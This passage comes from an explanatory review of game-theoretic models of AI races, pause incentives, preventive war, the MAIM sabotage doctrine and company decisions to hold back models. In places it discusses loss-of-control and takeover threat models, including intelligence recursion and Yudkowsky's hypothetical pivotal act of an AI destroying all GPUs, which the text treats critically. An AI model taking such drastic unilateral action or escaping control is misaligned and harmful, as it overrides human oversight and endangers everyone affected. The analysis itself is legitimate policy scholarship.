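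In this model, a state that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one of them still builds superintelligence and does so safely. Pausing here is closer to slow, careful development than to the moratorium the authors have in mind.

Suppose the two states are equally capable, W is 1 and both are pausing. If one breaks away, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 82 per cent, but it creates a 12 per cent risk of catastrophe. By the paper's formulas, breaking away stops being worthwhile when C reaches about 1.6. If the rival is racing, a state that pauses lowers its own chance of winning from 50 to 18 per cent but lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to 12 per cent, because the careless rival usually wins. Pausing alone is therefore worthwhile only when C is at least 8.9.

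| Two equally capable states | Both pausing is stable from | Pausing alone pays from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loser gets nothing (W = 1), σ = 0.1 | C = 1.6 | C = 8.9 |
| Loser gets nothing (W = 1), σ = 0.2 | C = 0.8 | C = 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30 per cent (W = 0.7), σ = 0.1 | C = 0.8 | C = 5.9 |

Below the first threshold, equal states race. Between the two thresholds, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, so the outcome depends on trust. Above the second, each state pauses regardless of what the other does.

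Roussel and colleagues interpret a high σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the states always builds it. A higher σ makes the contest more random, so the extra speed from racing adds less to a state's chance of winning.

A large lead makes a lone pause much more attractive. Suppose the leader would win 90 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. If it pauses while the follower races, it still wins 67 per cent of the time, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 15 to 5 per cent. For this leader, pausing alone is worthwhile once C reaches about 1, but the follower keeps racing until C reaches about 3.7. The paper calls the situation between these two values of C "Subversion", because a responsible leader gives a less responsible follower an opening. The follower would have raced anyway, so the pause doesn't provoke it, but the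 pause more than triples the follower's chance of winning.

In this model, the 15 per cent figure determines both how dangerous racing is and how much speed a state gains by racing. Doubling it to 30 per cent makes it easier for equal states to stop together, lowering the threshold for a stable mutual pause from 1.6 to 0.6. But the threshold for a lone pause rises from 8.9 to about 21, making it harder to stop alone, because a rival that cuts twice as much safety is almost certain to beat a state that pauses.

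Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see a loss of control as damaging, which would raise C. They cite open letters, polls, summits, new safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. This argument seems to be the weakest part of the paper. President Trump rescinded Biden's order soon after taking office, as Arbel and Tokson point out, and a government can set up a safety institute without believing that a catastrophe would be several times as bad as defeat.

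### Why a shared catastrophe may deter nobody

David Tan, a finance scholar, reaches a bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In his model, two states compete to be the first to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their expected payoffs are:

- First mover: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Second mover: SπV − (1 − π)D

Here V is the value of AGI if it works safely, π is the probability that it does, S is the second mover's share of that value, D is the damage a catastrophe does to each state, and I is the first mover's investment. Tan expects S to be close to zero because he assumes the winner will dominate the loser militarily and economically.

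The expected damage, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares moving first with moving second. Moving first is better whenever V is greater than I divided by (1 − 2S)π, however large D is.

For example, if π is 0.8, I is 10, D is 100 and S is zero, moving first beats moving second once V is above 12.5, but the first mover expects to gain from deployment only when V is above 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the *suicide region*. If V is 20, the first mover expects to lose 14, but it deploys anyway because it would expect to lose 20 by coming second. If D rises to 1,000, the bottom of the region stays at 12.5 and the top rises to 262.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which states deploy AGI at an expected loss.

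Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a nuclear first strike can expect to survive if its rival also fears retaliation, so the damage a war would cause is a reason not to strike. Refraining from deploying AGI doesn't protect a state in this way, because its rival's AGI could destroy it anyway.

The pressure to move first is greater when a state thinks it is more careful than its rival. If it puts its own chance of safe deployment at 80 per cent and its rival's at 70 per cent, moving first lowers its expected damage by 10 in the example above. That covers the entire investment, so the state would deploy AGI of almost any value. Tan calls this gain the "saviour premium". It grows with D, so a frightening accident that raises a state's estimate of D could lead it to speed up if it trusts only itself to deploy safely.

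However, the calculation compares deploying first with watching the rival deploy, and leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys. Both would then get zero, which is better than losing 14, so a state in the suicide region that trusted its rival to wait would do better to wait too. Tan leaves this possibility out because he assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate by default. His result therefore applies to states that expect their rival to deploy first if they wait.

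Tan expects voluntary pause agreements to fail because they don't change what states gain or lose. For the same reason, he doubts that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would stop the race. He looks instead for policies that change these payoffs.

One is liability, under which whoever deploys AGI would first post collateral and would forfeit it if the system had no independent safety certificate. In the example, collateral of 200, twice the damage to one state, would raise the deployment threshold to 62.5, the value at which deployment benefits the two states taken together. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, though smaller sums would still shrink the suicide region. Between states, it is also unclear who would hold the money.

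Another option is to share the prize. Guaranteeing the second mover 40 per cent of the value has the same effect in the example as the collateral, and an equal split removes any reason to move first. But a winner as dominant as Tan imagines could refuse to share.

Tan expects inspections to help early in a race. A leader that sees its rival is far from deploying AGI can take its time, which is the model's best case for slowing down alone. Near the end, inspections could have the opposite effect, because a follower that sees it is about to lose might rush out an unsafe system. Tan would therefore combine inspections with prize-sharing.

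### Whether the rival is bound to race

Leonard Dung, one of Roussel's co-authors, and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the assumption that a rival will race whatever happens. *Against racing to AGI* begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then revise the payoffs in three steps.

1. They lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1, because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including nuclear war. It also undermines safety research. A test for dangerous capabilities is of little use to a developer that cannot afford to stop when a model fails it.
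2. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser. Domination might require a very large lead, which is hard to keep when spies can steal AI models.
3. They raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because states that cooperate can reduce the risks further.

| | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
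| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The result is a stag hunt. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes. Katzke and Futerman had already argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that states face a problem of trust, because the military advantage that makes superintelligence worth racing for also makes the race extremely dangerous.

In the final table, as in any stag hunt, a state still does better by racing if its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum aren't sure this is right, because human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. They take no stand on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. They argue that such certainty is unrealistic and that holding back makes a rival less likely to race.

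Much therefore depends on what the rival is doing. In July 2025, the two authors wrote that they did not think a race to AGI had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were publishing many of their best models. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still see no sign that China is determined to race to superintelligence. They recommend that the United States pursue safety both alone and with others, which need not include a pause. But they also quote President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A Chinese official who read that could reasonably conclude that the United States was already racing.

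### A race without a finish line

In Roussel's and Tan's models, the contest ends when one state builds or deploys the decisive system. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI competition has no such end point. New military technologies have usually spread to other countries able to build them, and Arbel and Tokson expect AI to spread faster. A state could win permanently only by conquering or crippling its rival, which is a very different policy from investing in research.

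They also argue that racing ahead speeds up followers. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering. The company revealed little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Followers can also train their models on a leader's outputs, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies did this using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

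If Arbel and Tokson are right, the winner's advantage is much smaller than the other papers usually assume. In Roussel's model, with equal states and σ at 0.1, lowering that advantage (W) from 1 to 0.2 makes a mutual pause stable however harmful a catastrophe would be. It also lowers the threshold for a lone pause from 8.9 to about 1. Giving the second mover a larger share has a similar effect in Tan's model.

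Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, but they attribute this to factories and practical know-how that are hard to copy. AI that improves itself is a harder case for them because it could turn a short lead into a long one. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. Much of their argument depends on that forecast, which is far from certain. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents may already be producing the early stages of a self-improvement feedback loop.

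If followers learn from the leader, they should also slow down when the leader stops. *Agreements Have a Clock* models this effect. In its illustrative calibration, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has halted, because 81 per cent of the follower's progress initially comes from the leader's discoveries. A follower with as much computing power as the leader relies less on those discoveries and catches up in 4.4 months. The six-month and 12-month figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so they do not measure China's real position.

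In the same model, slowing down without stopping can make a catastrophe more likely. A monthly ceiling on risk lowers the leader's own chance of causing one, but it raises the chance for the world as a whole if the follower keeps racing. The ceiling slows the leader mostly towards the end of the race, when the follower can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability.

### Where the models disagree about a lone pause

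The main disagreement is over whether one state can make a catastrophe less likely by stopping while its rival races. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that it cannot. In their model, both countries suffer the full harm of a catastrophe if either accelerates its development. A country that expects its rival to accelerate therefore does better to accelerate too, however severe the catastrophe would be, as in the two-company game with a shared disaster.

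Tan's basic model has the same feature, since a state faces the same risk whether it deploys AGI or its rival does. In Roussel's model, the risk depends on which state wins. A careful state prevents the catastrophe by winning, so a lone pause can be worthwhile. If the model had a 15 per cent risk whenever either state raced, a lone pause would never be worthwhile, however large C was.

Neither assumption is quite realistic. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might be more dangerous than one. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the losing state might still build its own superintelligence. In that case, a careful state's victory would prevent a catastrophe only if the winner could also stop or contain the loser's system.

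Tan also disagrees with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum about whether a pause can change the rival's plans. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given, so a state that waits only lets the rival win. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that restraint can persuade the rival to hold back, but they don't estimate how likely that is. Their case for stopping first depends on that probability, which each government would have to judge for itself.

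## Arguments over stopping other actors' AI by force

A state that is falling behind in AI can race, pause, or attack the leader's project before the lead becomes decisive. Political scientists have long studied why states attack rivals that are growing stronger, and their work helps show when a pause by the leader would make such an attack less likely.

### Why a declining state attacks

War destroys lives and wealth, so there is usually a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why rational leaders may fail to reach one. Each side may hide its strength and bluff about its willingness to fight. Or they may face a *commitment problem*, in which neither side can trust the other to keep to a settlement both would accept, because no higher authority will enforce it.

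Fearon compares such states to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Neither can rely on the other's promise because there is no sheriff to enforce it. Repeated dealings don't help, since the first betrayal would kill the one betrayed.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that a large and rapid shift in power is the mechanism behind several kinds of war. In a *preventive war*, a declining state fights now because it expects to be weaker later.

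Suppose two states dispute a stake worth 100. The winner of a war would take all of it, and each side would lose 20 by fighting. One state has a 0.5 chance of winning today, but its rival is building an AI system that will reduce that chance to 0.2. Suppose also that if they stay at peace, they will later divide the stake in proportion to their chances of winning a war then.

An attack now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to the declining state, while waiting is worth 20, so it attacks. It would lose 30 from its decline in power, which is more than the 20 it would lose from a war.

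The war also leaves the rising state with an expected 30. Both states would do better if the rising state promised its rival 35 permanently and kept 65 for itself. But once the rising state has a 0.8 chance of winning, it can demand 80, and the declining state knows this in advance.

Now suppose the rising state pauses its AI project and inspectors verify the pause, so the declining state's chance falls only to 0.4. The loss of power is now worth 10, less than the cost of war, so the declining state prefers to wait.

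| | Later chance of winning | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No pause | 0.2 | 30 | 20 |
| Verified pause | 0.4 | 30 | 40 |

A leader's restraint can thus remove the motive to strike even if relations between the two states don't improve. Verification doesn't have to be perfect. If the declining state suspects that the pause is a sham and that its chance will still fall to 0.2, it waits as long as it thinks the pause is more likely to be real than fake. However, the pause must reduce the eventual shift in power, because if it only delays the same fall by three months, the motive to attack returns three months later.

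The result also depends on how hard the leader bargains. A ruthless leader would leave its rival only what the rival could expect from fighting, which after the pause is 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20. That is less than the 30 the rival could expect from attacking now, so the pause would not prevent war. The leader therefore has to reassure its rival about how it will use its power as well as how much power it will have.

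A rising state can sometimes avoid war by making concessions while its rival is still strong. This works best when power shifts slowly. If power shifts suddenly, the rival may lose more than the rising state can concede in time, and many people fear that AI will cause a sudden shift.

Better information can make war more likely too. Powell points out that Britain spent much of the 1930s unsure what Hitler wanted. As it learned more, it became confident that he wanted more than it would ever concede. A developer that pauses and explains in detail what its AI can do might similarly convince a foreign government that the developer is cautious, but also that the technology is as powerful as the government feared. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, draws a related dilemma from research at RAND in his newsletter *Import AI 430*. War over AI becomes more likely if leaders believe in powerful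 AI, which complicates the case for telling them about it.

### Whether a leader can promise not to use its lead

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a leader that keeps building AI but promises not to use it to threaten other countries' survival. The paper focuses on the United States, whose adversaries might otherwise fear a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough power to get its way everywhere and indefinitely. Unlike a pause, this kind of restraint limits how the leader uses its power but does not limit the shift in power itself.

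Such promises are hard to believe. An aggressive government could act restrained until it had the advantage and then break its word. Penalties that look large today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. States usually keep their promises to one another because they expect to deal with each other again, but a state that dominates everyone may no longer need anybody's cooperation. Even a sincere promise might not last, because governments get replaced and power can change the people who hold it.

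Patell and Guest put more hope in measures that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to abuse its advantage. One option is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Oscar Delaney describes a stricter version, in which the AI would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to build a successor that lacked this rule. He suspects that the United States would not want to accept such a strict limit.

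An uncertain rival needs less reassurance. Patell and Guest note that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that the United States would use it against the rival. If a rival thinks each of these three claims is 80 per cent likely to be true, independently of the others, the probability that all three are true is about 51 per cent. In the example above, this cuts the expected loss of power from 30 to about 15, so the rival would not attack even without a pause. A modest promise might keep a more worried rival below its threshold for attacking.

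A pause at one private company may do little to reassure a rival state. Patell and Guest cite research on how the Chinese military reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. An official who thinks this way would probably look at the most advanced American project still running, even if another company had paused.

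### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

MAIM relies on threats rather than the promises that Patell and Guest rely on. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. The proposal has three main premises.

1. One state's superintelligence would threaten every other state's survival. If the state kept control of the system, it might be able to build weapons that defeated nuclear deterrence. If it lost control, the system itself would be the threat.
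2. A small lead could suddenly become overwhelming through an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement.
3. States can detect and disrupt such a project. It needs expensive hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to hide underground easily, most AI companies have weak security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.

Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) conclude that no state would dare to bid for dominance, because its rivals would sabotage the attempt. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor followed the same logic. MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in that the threat is to stop a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack.

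The proposed ladder of escalation runs from covert interference with training to physical damage to data centres. Its lower steps are meant to show a rival that it has alarmed others and to leave time for talks before anyone escalates further. Delaney extends the ladder as far as nuclear weapons, though he thinks China would be much less likely to take each further step.

For MAIM to work, governments would also need to discuss in advance which projects they would find intolerable, and see enough of one another's work to recognise such a project, at first by spying and later through agreed inspections. They would have to avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that rivals thought they were preparing a bid for dominance. Delaney adds that a government that wanted MAIM to work might build data centres far from towns and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people. It would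 be strange for a government to leave its most valuable machines open to attack on purpose, and the decision would be hard to defend at an election.

Delaney has estimated the chance that MAIM describes what will happen, using the United States as the leader and China as the potential attacker. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. The figures are one researcher's guesses, but they show how an argument can have an improbable conclusion even when each step is likely. Raising each figure by ten percentage points would still give only 39 per cent.

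He also notes that a government that gave in to threats could say it was slowing down because of its own safety worries. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this from a real unilateral safety action. This explanation might also be useful, since leaders find it easier to back down if they don't have to admit it.

### Red lines and visibility

Critics first objected that there was no clear *red line*, the point at which a state would attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrast AI progress with a nuclear launch, which is a single, unmistakable event. AI improves in small steps, so whoever is ahead could keep advancing without any one step being large enough to justify an attack.

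Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line, which a country would cross by having a huge fleet of AI systems design the next generation by themselves. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

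Ambiguity probably deters some attacks, but the power grid is an easier case, because both sides know what an attack on it would look like. AI research is being automated gradually, with no obvious stopping point between today's practice and full automation, so a leader that wanted to avoid an attack would not know how much restraint was enough.

In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis tests the proposal against the usual conditions for successful deterrence and finds that it falls short. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a halt to dangerous AI development. One worry is that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years, and that inspections would let states set earlier red lines. If Abecassis is right about the speed, though, those earlier lines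 would have to cover AI research that companies consider normal.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states will find it harder to observe one another's progress than MAIM assumes. Developers might spread training across many sites or hide it. (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which also published his reply to Arnold.) Wildeford and Delaney point out that even when a rival can see a project, it may struggle to tell what the resulting AI can do. Delaney adds that many influential people in China doubt that today's approach will lead to superintelligence, so China might have good intelligence about American projects and still miss their importance.

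Misreading a rival could start a war. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published within days of the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warn that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity. They call the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but they blame the race to superintelligence and say that MAIM would reduce the danger through talks, transparency and inspections. This is a fair reply for the long term, but in the short term states would have a doctrine of sabotage before they had the inspections that are supposed to make it safe. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to persuade governments to accept inspections. It might, but it could also frighten them into becoming more secretive.

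### Whether sabotage would work

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that attacks would stop a determined state, which could rebuild its data centres, move training elsewhere or put its most important machines underground. Michael Mazarr, who co-wrote the RAND commentary, goes further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

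Rehman and colleagues argue that threatening to sabotage a rival state's AI programme gives that state little reason to halt the programme, because it loses the programme either way.

Suppose a state values superintelligence at 100 and thinks it has a one-in-four chance of finishing before anyone stops it. If either halting or being attacked would leave it with nothing, racing is worth 25 and halting zero, so it races. But a state that halts would normally keep its data centres and existing AI models. If these are worth 30 and an attack would destroy them, halting becomes the better choice. Rehman and colleagues therefore seem to overstate the point, though a threat would work better alongside an offer that made halting more attractive.

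In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even against a state that refused to halt. That state would have to spend money on protection, which would slow its research. It might also avoid the riskiest methods, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Claiming that sabotage gains time is more modest than claiming that the threat of it deters states. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on the risk of war.

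### Escalation and the chance of war

An attack on a nuclear power's data centres could escalate to nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war, and the United States might expect this and ignore China's threats.

If an attack in the earlier example carried a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear war that the attacker considered as bad as losing 500, its expected cost would rise by 50 to 70. The declining state would then no longer attack, even if waiting reduced its chance of winning to zero.

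Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change, and point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. They argue that trying to dominate the world through superintelligence could itself count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. Rehman and colleagues had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja say these words better describe the bid for dominance. However, a country under attack would respond according to its own view of who started the conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja also concede that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' AI.

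Rendall and colleagues name defeat, war and losing control of AI as three dangers of racing. They give several reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Sabotage might fail. The two leading countries also both have nuclear weapons, which makes it hard to imagine either going to war over something that looks harmless.

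They also explain why a government might use force anyway. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take that risk again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, particularly if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war between China and the United States. Because AI capabilities are hard to measure, both sides could enter a confrontation expecting to win.

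Much of the fear rests on the idea that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, for instance by finding submarines or intercepting every missile. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon, in a chapter of Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, a rival has much less reason to attack. But Rendall and colleagues note that a mistaken fear of a first strike could still make states quick to fire in a crisis.

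Estimates of the danger vary widely. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and work by Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND at the low end. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early version of the RAND work by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables the risk depends on.

### Protection as an alternative to threats

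Contrary to MAIM's recommendations, Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects and to protect their own by dispersing, hiding and defending them. He thinks superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment will force a state to choose between attack and defeat. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience, and their strategy does not include slowing AI development.

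Mazarr objects that nuclear peace held during the Cold War because neither side could carry out a successful first strike, whereas MAIM needs both sides to remain able to strike first. Fearon's theory gives this objection some support. He shows that no peaceful settlement is stable if striking first improves a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of the stake. With costs of 20 each and a stake of 100, the limit is 0.4. A state that would win 75 per cent of the time by striking first and 30 per cent by striking second would gain 0.45, which is over the limit. The advantage of striking first at data centres may be smaller than this, because a country that loses its data centres can still fire missiles at the attacker's data centres.

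Protection carries a risk while it is being built. In the running example, suppose finished protection lowered the declining state's present chance of success from 0.5 to 0.35. An attack would then be worth 15, less than the 20 from waiting, so the declining state would hold back. But protection takes years to build, and the old figures apply until it is finished. A rival that saw it being built would therefore have a reason to attack early. Hendrycks and Khoja are right to worry about this period. The promises Mazarr proposes would matter most then, but they would also be hardest to believe.

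A pause might help with this problem, because the rival would have less to fear from waiting if the leader slowed its AI development while protecting its data centres. None of these proposals combines a slowdown with this protection. Frelinger and Mueller explicitly leave the pace of development unchanged, and Mazarr wants continued investment so that the United States does not fall behind.

### One project that stops all the others

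Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has argued for private action to stop others by force. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he wrote that building one safe AI would not be enough, because less careful projects would soon be able to build a dangerous one. The first project to succeed would therefore have to carry out a *pivotal act*, an action drastic enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example was an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. He meant it to indicate the power required and did not recommend it as a plan.

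Yudkowsky's argument is also a criticism of ordinary pauses. If every developer will eventually be able to cause the disaster, and at least one will be careless, one company's restraint only delays it.

The researcher Andrew Critch objected in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that a company's plan to shut down everyone else's AI by force does harm long before the company carries it out, because the plan gives others a reason to treat the company as an enemy. Rivals will be less willing to cooperate on safety, governments will trust the company less, and its own staff may come to distrust one another.

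The commitment problem shows how strong this reaction could be. A leader with such a plan is telling its rivals that they will have no chance of prevailing if it succeeds. With the earlier numbers, a rival would lose 50 if the plan worked and 20 by attacking. It would therefore attack, or race harder if it could not attack, once it thought the plan was more than 40 per cent likely to work, even if the leader's intentions were good.

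The company could keep its plan secret, but that would help only until it leaked. If people knew that safety-minded companies sometimes had such plans, they would have reason to suspect any that became secretive, including those that had only paused development.

Critch preferred what he called a pivotal process, in which many people and institutions help make the world safe. A company with very capable AI could use it to demonstrate the danger and help governments enforce rules. Yudkowsky was much less hopeful that institutions would respond in time. If he is right that everyone will otherwise die, provoking rivals may be justified. But this requires great confidence that the disaster will happen, that every other remedy will fail, and that the AI carrying out the act can be trusted. The last is especially awkward because a project that fears it cannot control powerful AI would be trusting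 one to use force across the whole world.

Yudkowsky later turned to governments, calling in a 2023 *Time* article for an international ban on large training runs and for states to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. Such an attack resembles the top step of MAIM's escalation ladder, except that it would enforce a publicly known agreement.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even well-meaning actors may be wrong about whether force is necessary. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider cases where several actors can each take a step that affects everyone. If they judge independently, the actor with the most favourable opinion of the step decides for all of them, and is likely to overestimate its value.

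Suppose five actors could each carry out a pivotal act that would be a mistake, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so there is about a 41 per cent chance that at least one acts. With ten actors, the chance that at least one acts rises to about 65 per cent, even though each actor is no more likely to make the mistake.

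The calculation assumes that the actors err independently. If they all relied on the same faulty evidence, the figure could be as low as 10 per cent. If the five agreed to act only when a majority was in favour, and their errors were independent, the chance of a wrongful act would fall below 1 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that actors share what they know and weigh each other's views before acting alone.

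The curse is a problem for MAIM too. If five states could each sabotage an AI project, and each had a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a harmless project for a bid for dominance, there would again be a 41 per cent chance of an unjustified attack. Talks and inspections would help by letting the states correct one another, but only if the states were willing to listen, and a state that thinks its survival is at stake may not be.

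Rendall and colleagues apply the unilateralist's curse to AI development itself, where the least cautious developer can determine the outcome for everyone. If five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is again 41 per cent. The curse therefore counts against unilaterally building dangerous AI as well as against unilaterally using force to prevent it.

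This objection counts much less against an ordinary pause. A company that pauses by mistake loses money and time, but its competitors can carry on and it can start again. The harm spreads beyond the company only if the pause provokes others into doing something dangerous. A government that orders all its developers to stop imposes its judgement on more people, though it can also reverse the order.

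Rendall and colleagues also point out that the same arithmetic can be favourable. If one state discovers how to keep advanced AI under control and shares the method, others will probably adopt it, since no state wants its rivals to lose control. If five states each had a 10 per cent chance of making the discovery, the chance that at least one would make it would be 41 per cent. The United States set a precedent during the Cold War when it shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

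## Developers that paused training or held back models

Several AI companies have delayed their own training or kept finished models from the public. These cases are the closest thing to direct evidence of how competitors respond, because no AI company is known to have stopped its rivals by force.

### Cases before 2026

In 2022 Anthropic had a version of Claude that it could have released before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November. It kept developing the model but didn't offer it to the public until March 2023. Amodei later told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that the company hadn't been sure it wanted to "kick off a race". He said that waiting had "real commercial consequences" but set the company's culture.

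Anthropic held back a model, but the release of ChatGPT set off the race anyway, and OpenAI became the best-known company in the field. Anthropic had not announced its decision, so rivals could not respond to it. *Racing to Ruin* describes a similar situation, in which one firm stops and the other doesn't find out.

OpenAI stopped no training and withdrew no product when its board removed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023, though people sometimes count the removal as a safety action. The board's stated reason was that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and the law firm WilmerHale later concluded that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman returned within five days.

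The episode therefore isn't a unilateral safety action, but it shows a limitation of the game models, in which a firm can slow down whenever it likes. At a real company, staff who reject a slowdown can take their knowledge to a competitor. If OpenAI's employees had carried out their threat to join Microsoft, it would have gained most of OpenAI's expertise within days.

Two short delays followed in 2025. In February, shortly before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, the company postponed the release for almost a week of tests, decided the model was less capable than feared, and released it. Amodei called the decision painful. At the time, rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Anthropic was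 closing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion. The delay was too short to show whether it affected Anthropic's standing.

In July 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's first open model in years, which anyone would be able to download, while work on GPT-5 continued. He said the company needed to run more safety tests because it could never recall the model once it was out. Earlier that day, according to Liberal.gr's summary of a TechCrunch report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K2, an open model that beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several programming tests. Because Kimi K2 came out before the postponement, its release isn't evidence that a Chinese company exploited an American delay. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, since one of its vice-presidents said it wanted a model it could be proud of in every respect. OpenAI released the model in early August,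 less than four weeks after the postponement.

### Anthropic's restriction of Mythos

Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos is the clearest case of a company saying that restraint reduced its lead. Anthropic withheld the model from February to June 2026, and in April called it too dangerous for the public. An unauthorised group gained access on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic kept selling other models, including Claude Opus 4.7. In June it released a filtered public version, which the US government forced it to withdraw shortly afterwards.

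By then at least one rival was close. Fortune (2026) reported in July that officials had found capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 similar to those that had prompted the restrictions on Anthropic's models. This fits Amodei's later statement that the hold had probably used up much of a several-month lead. But he has not published the comparison behind this, and outsiders don't know what OpenAI had running internally in February.

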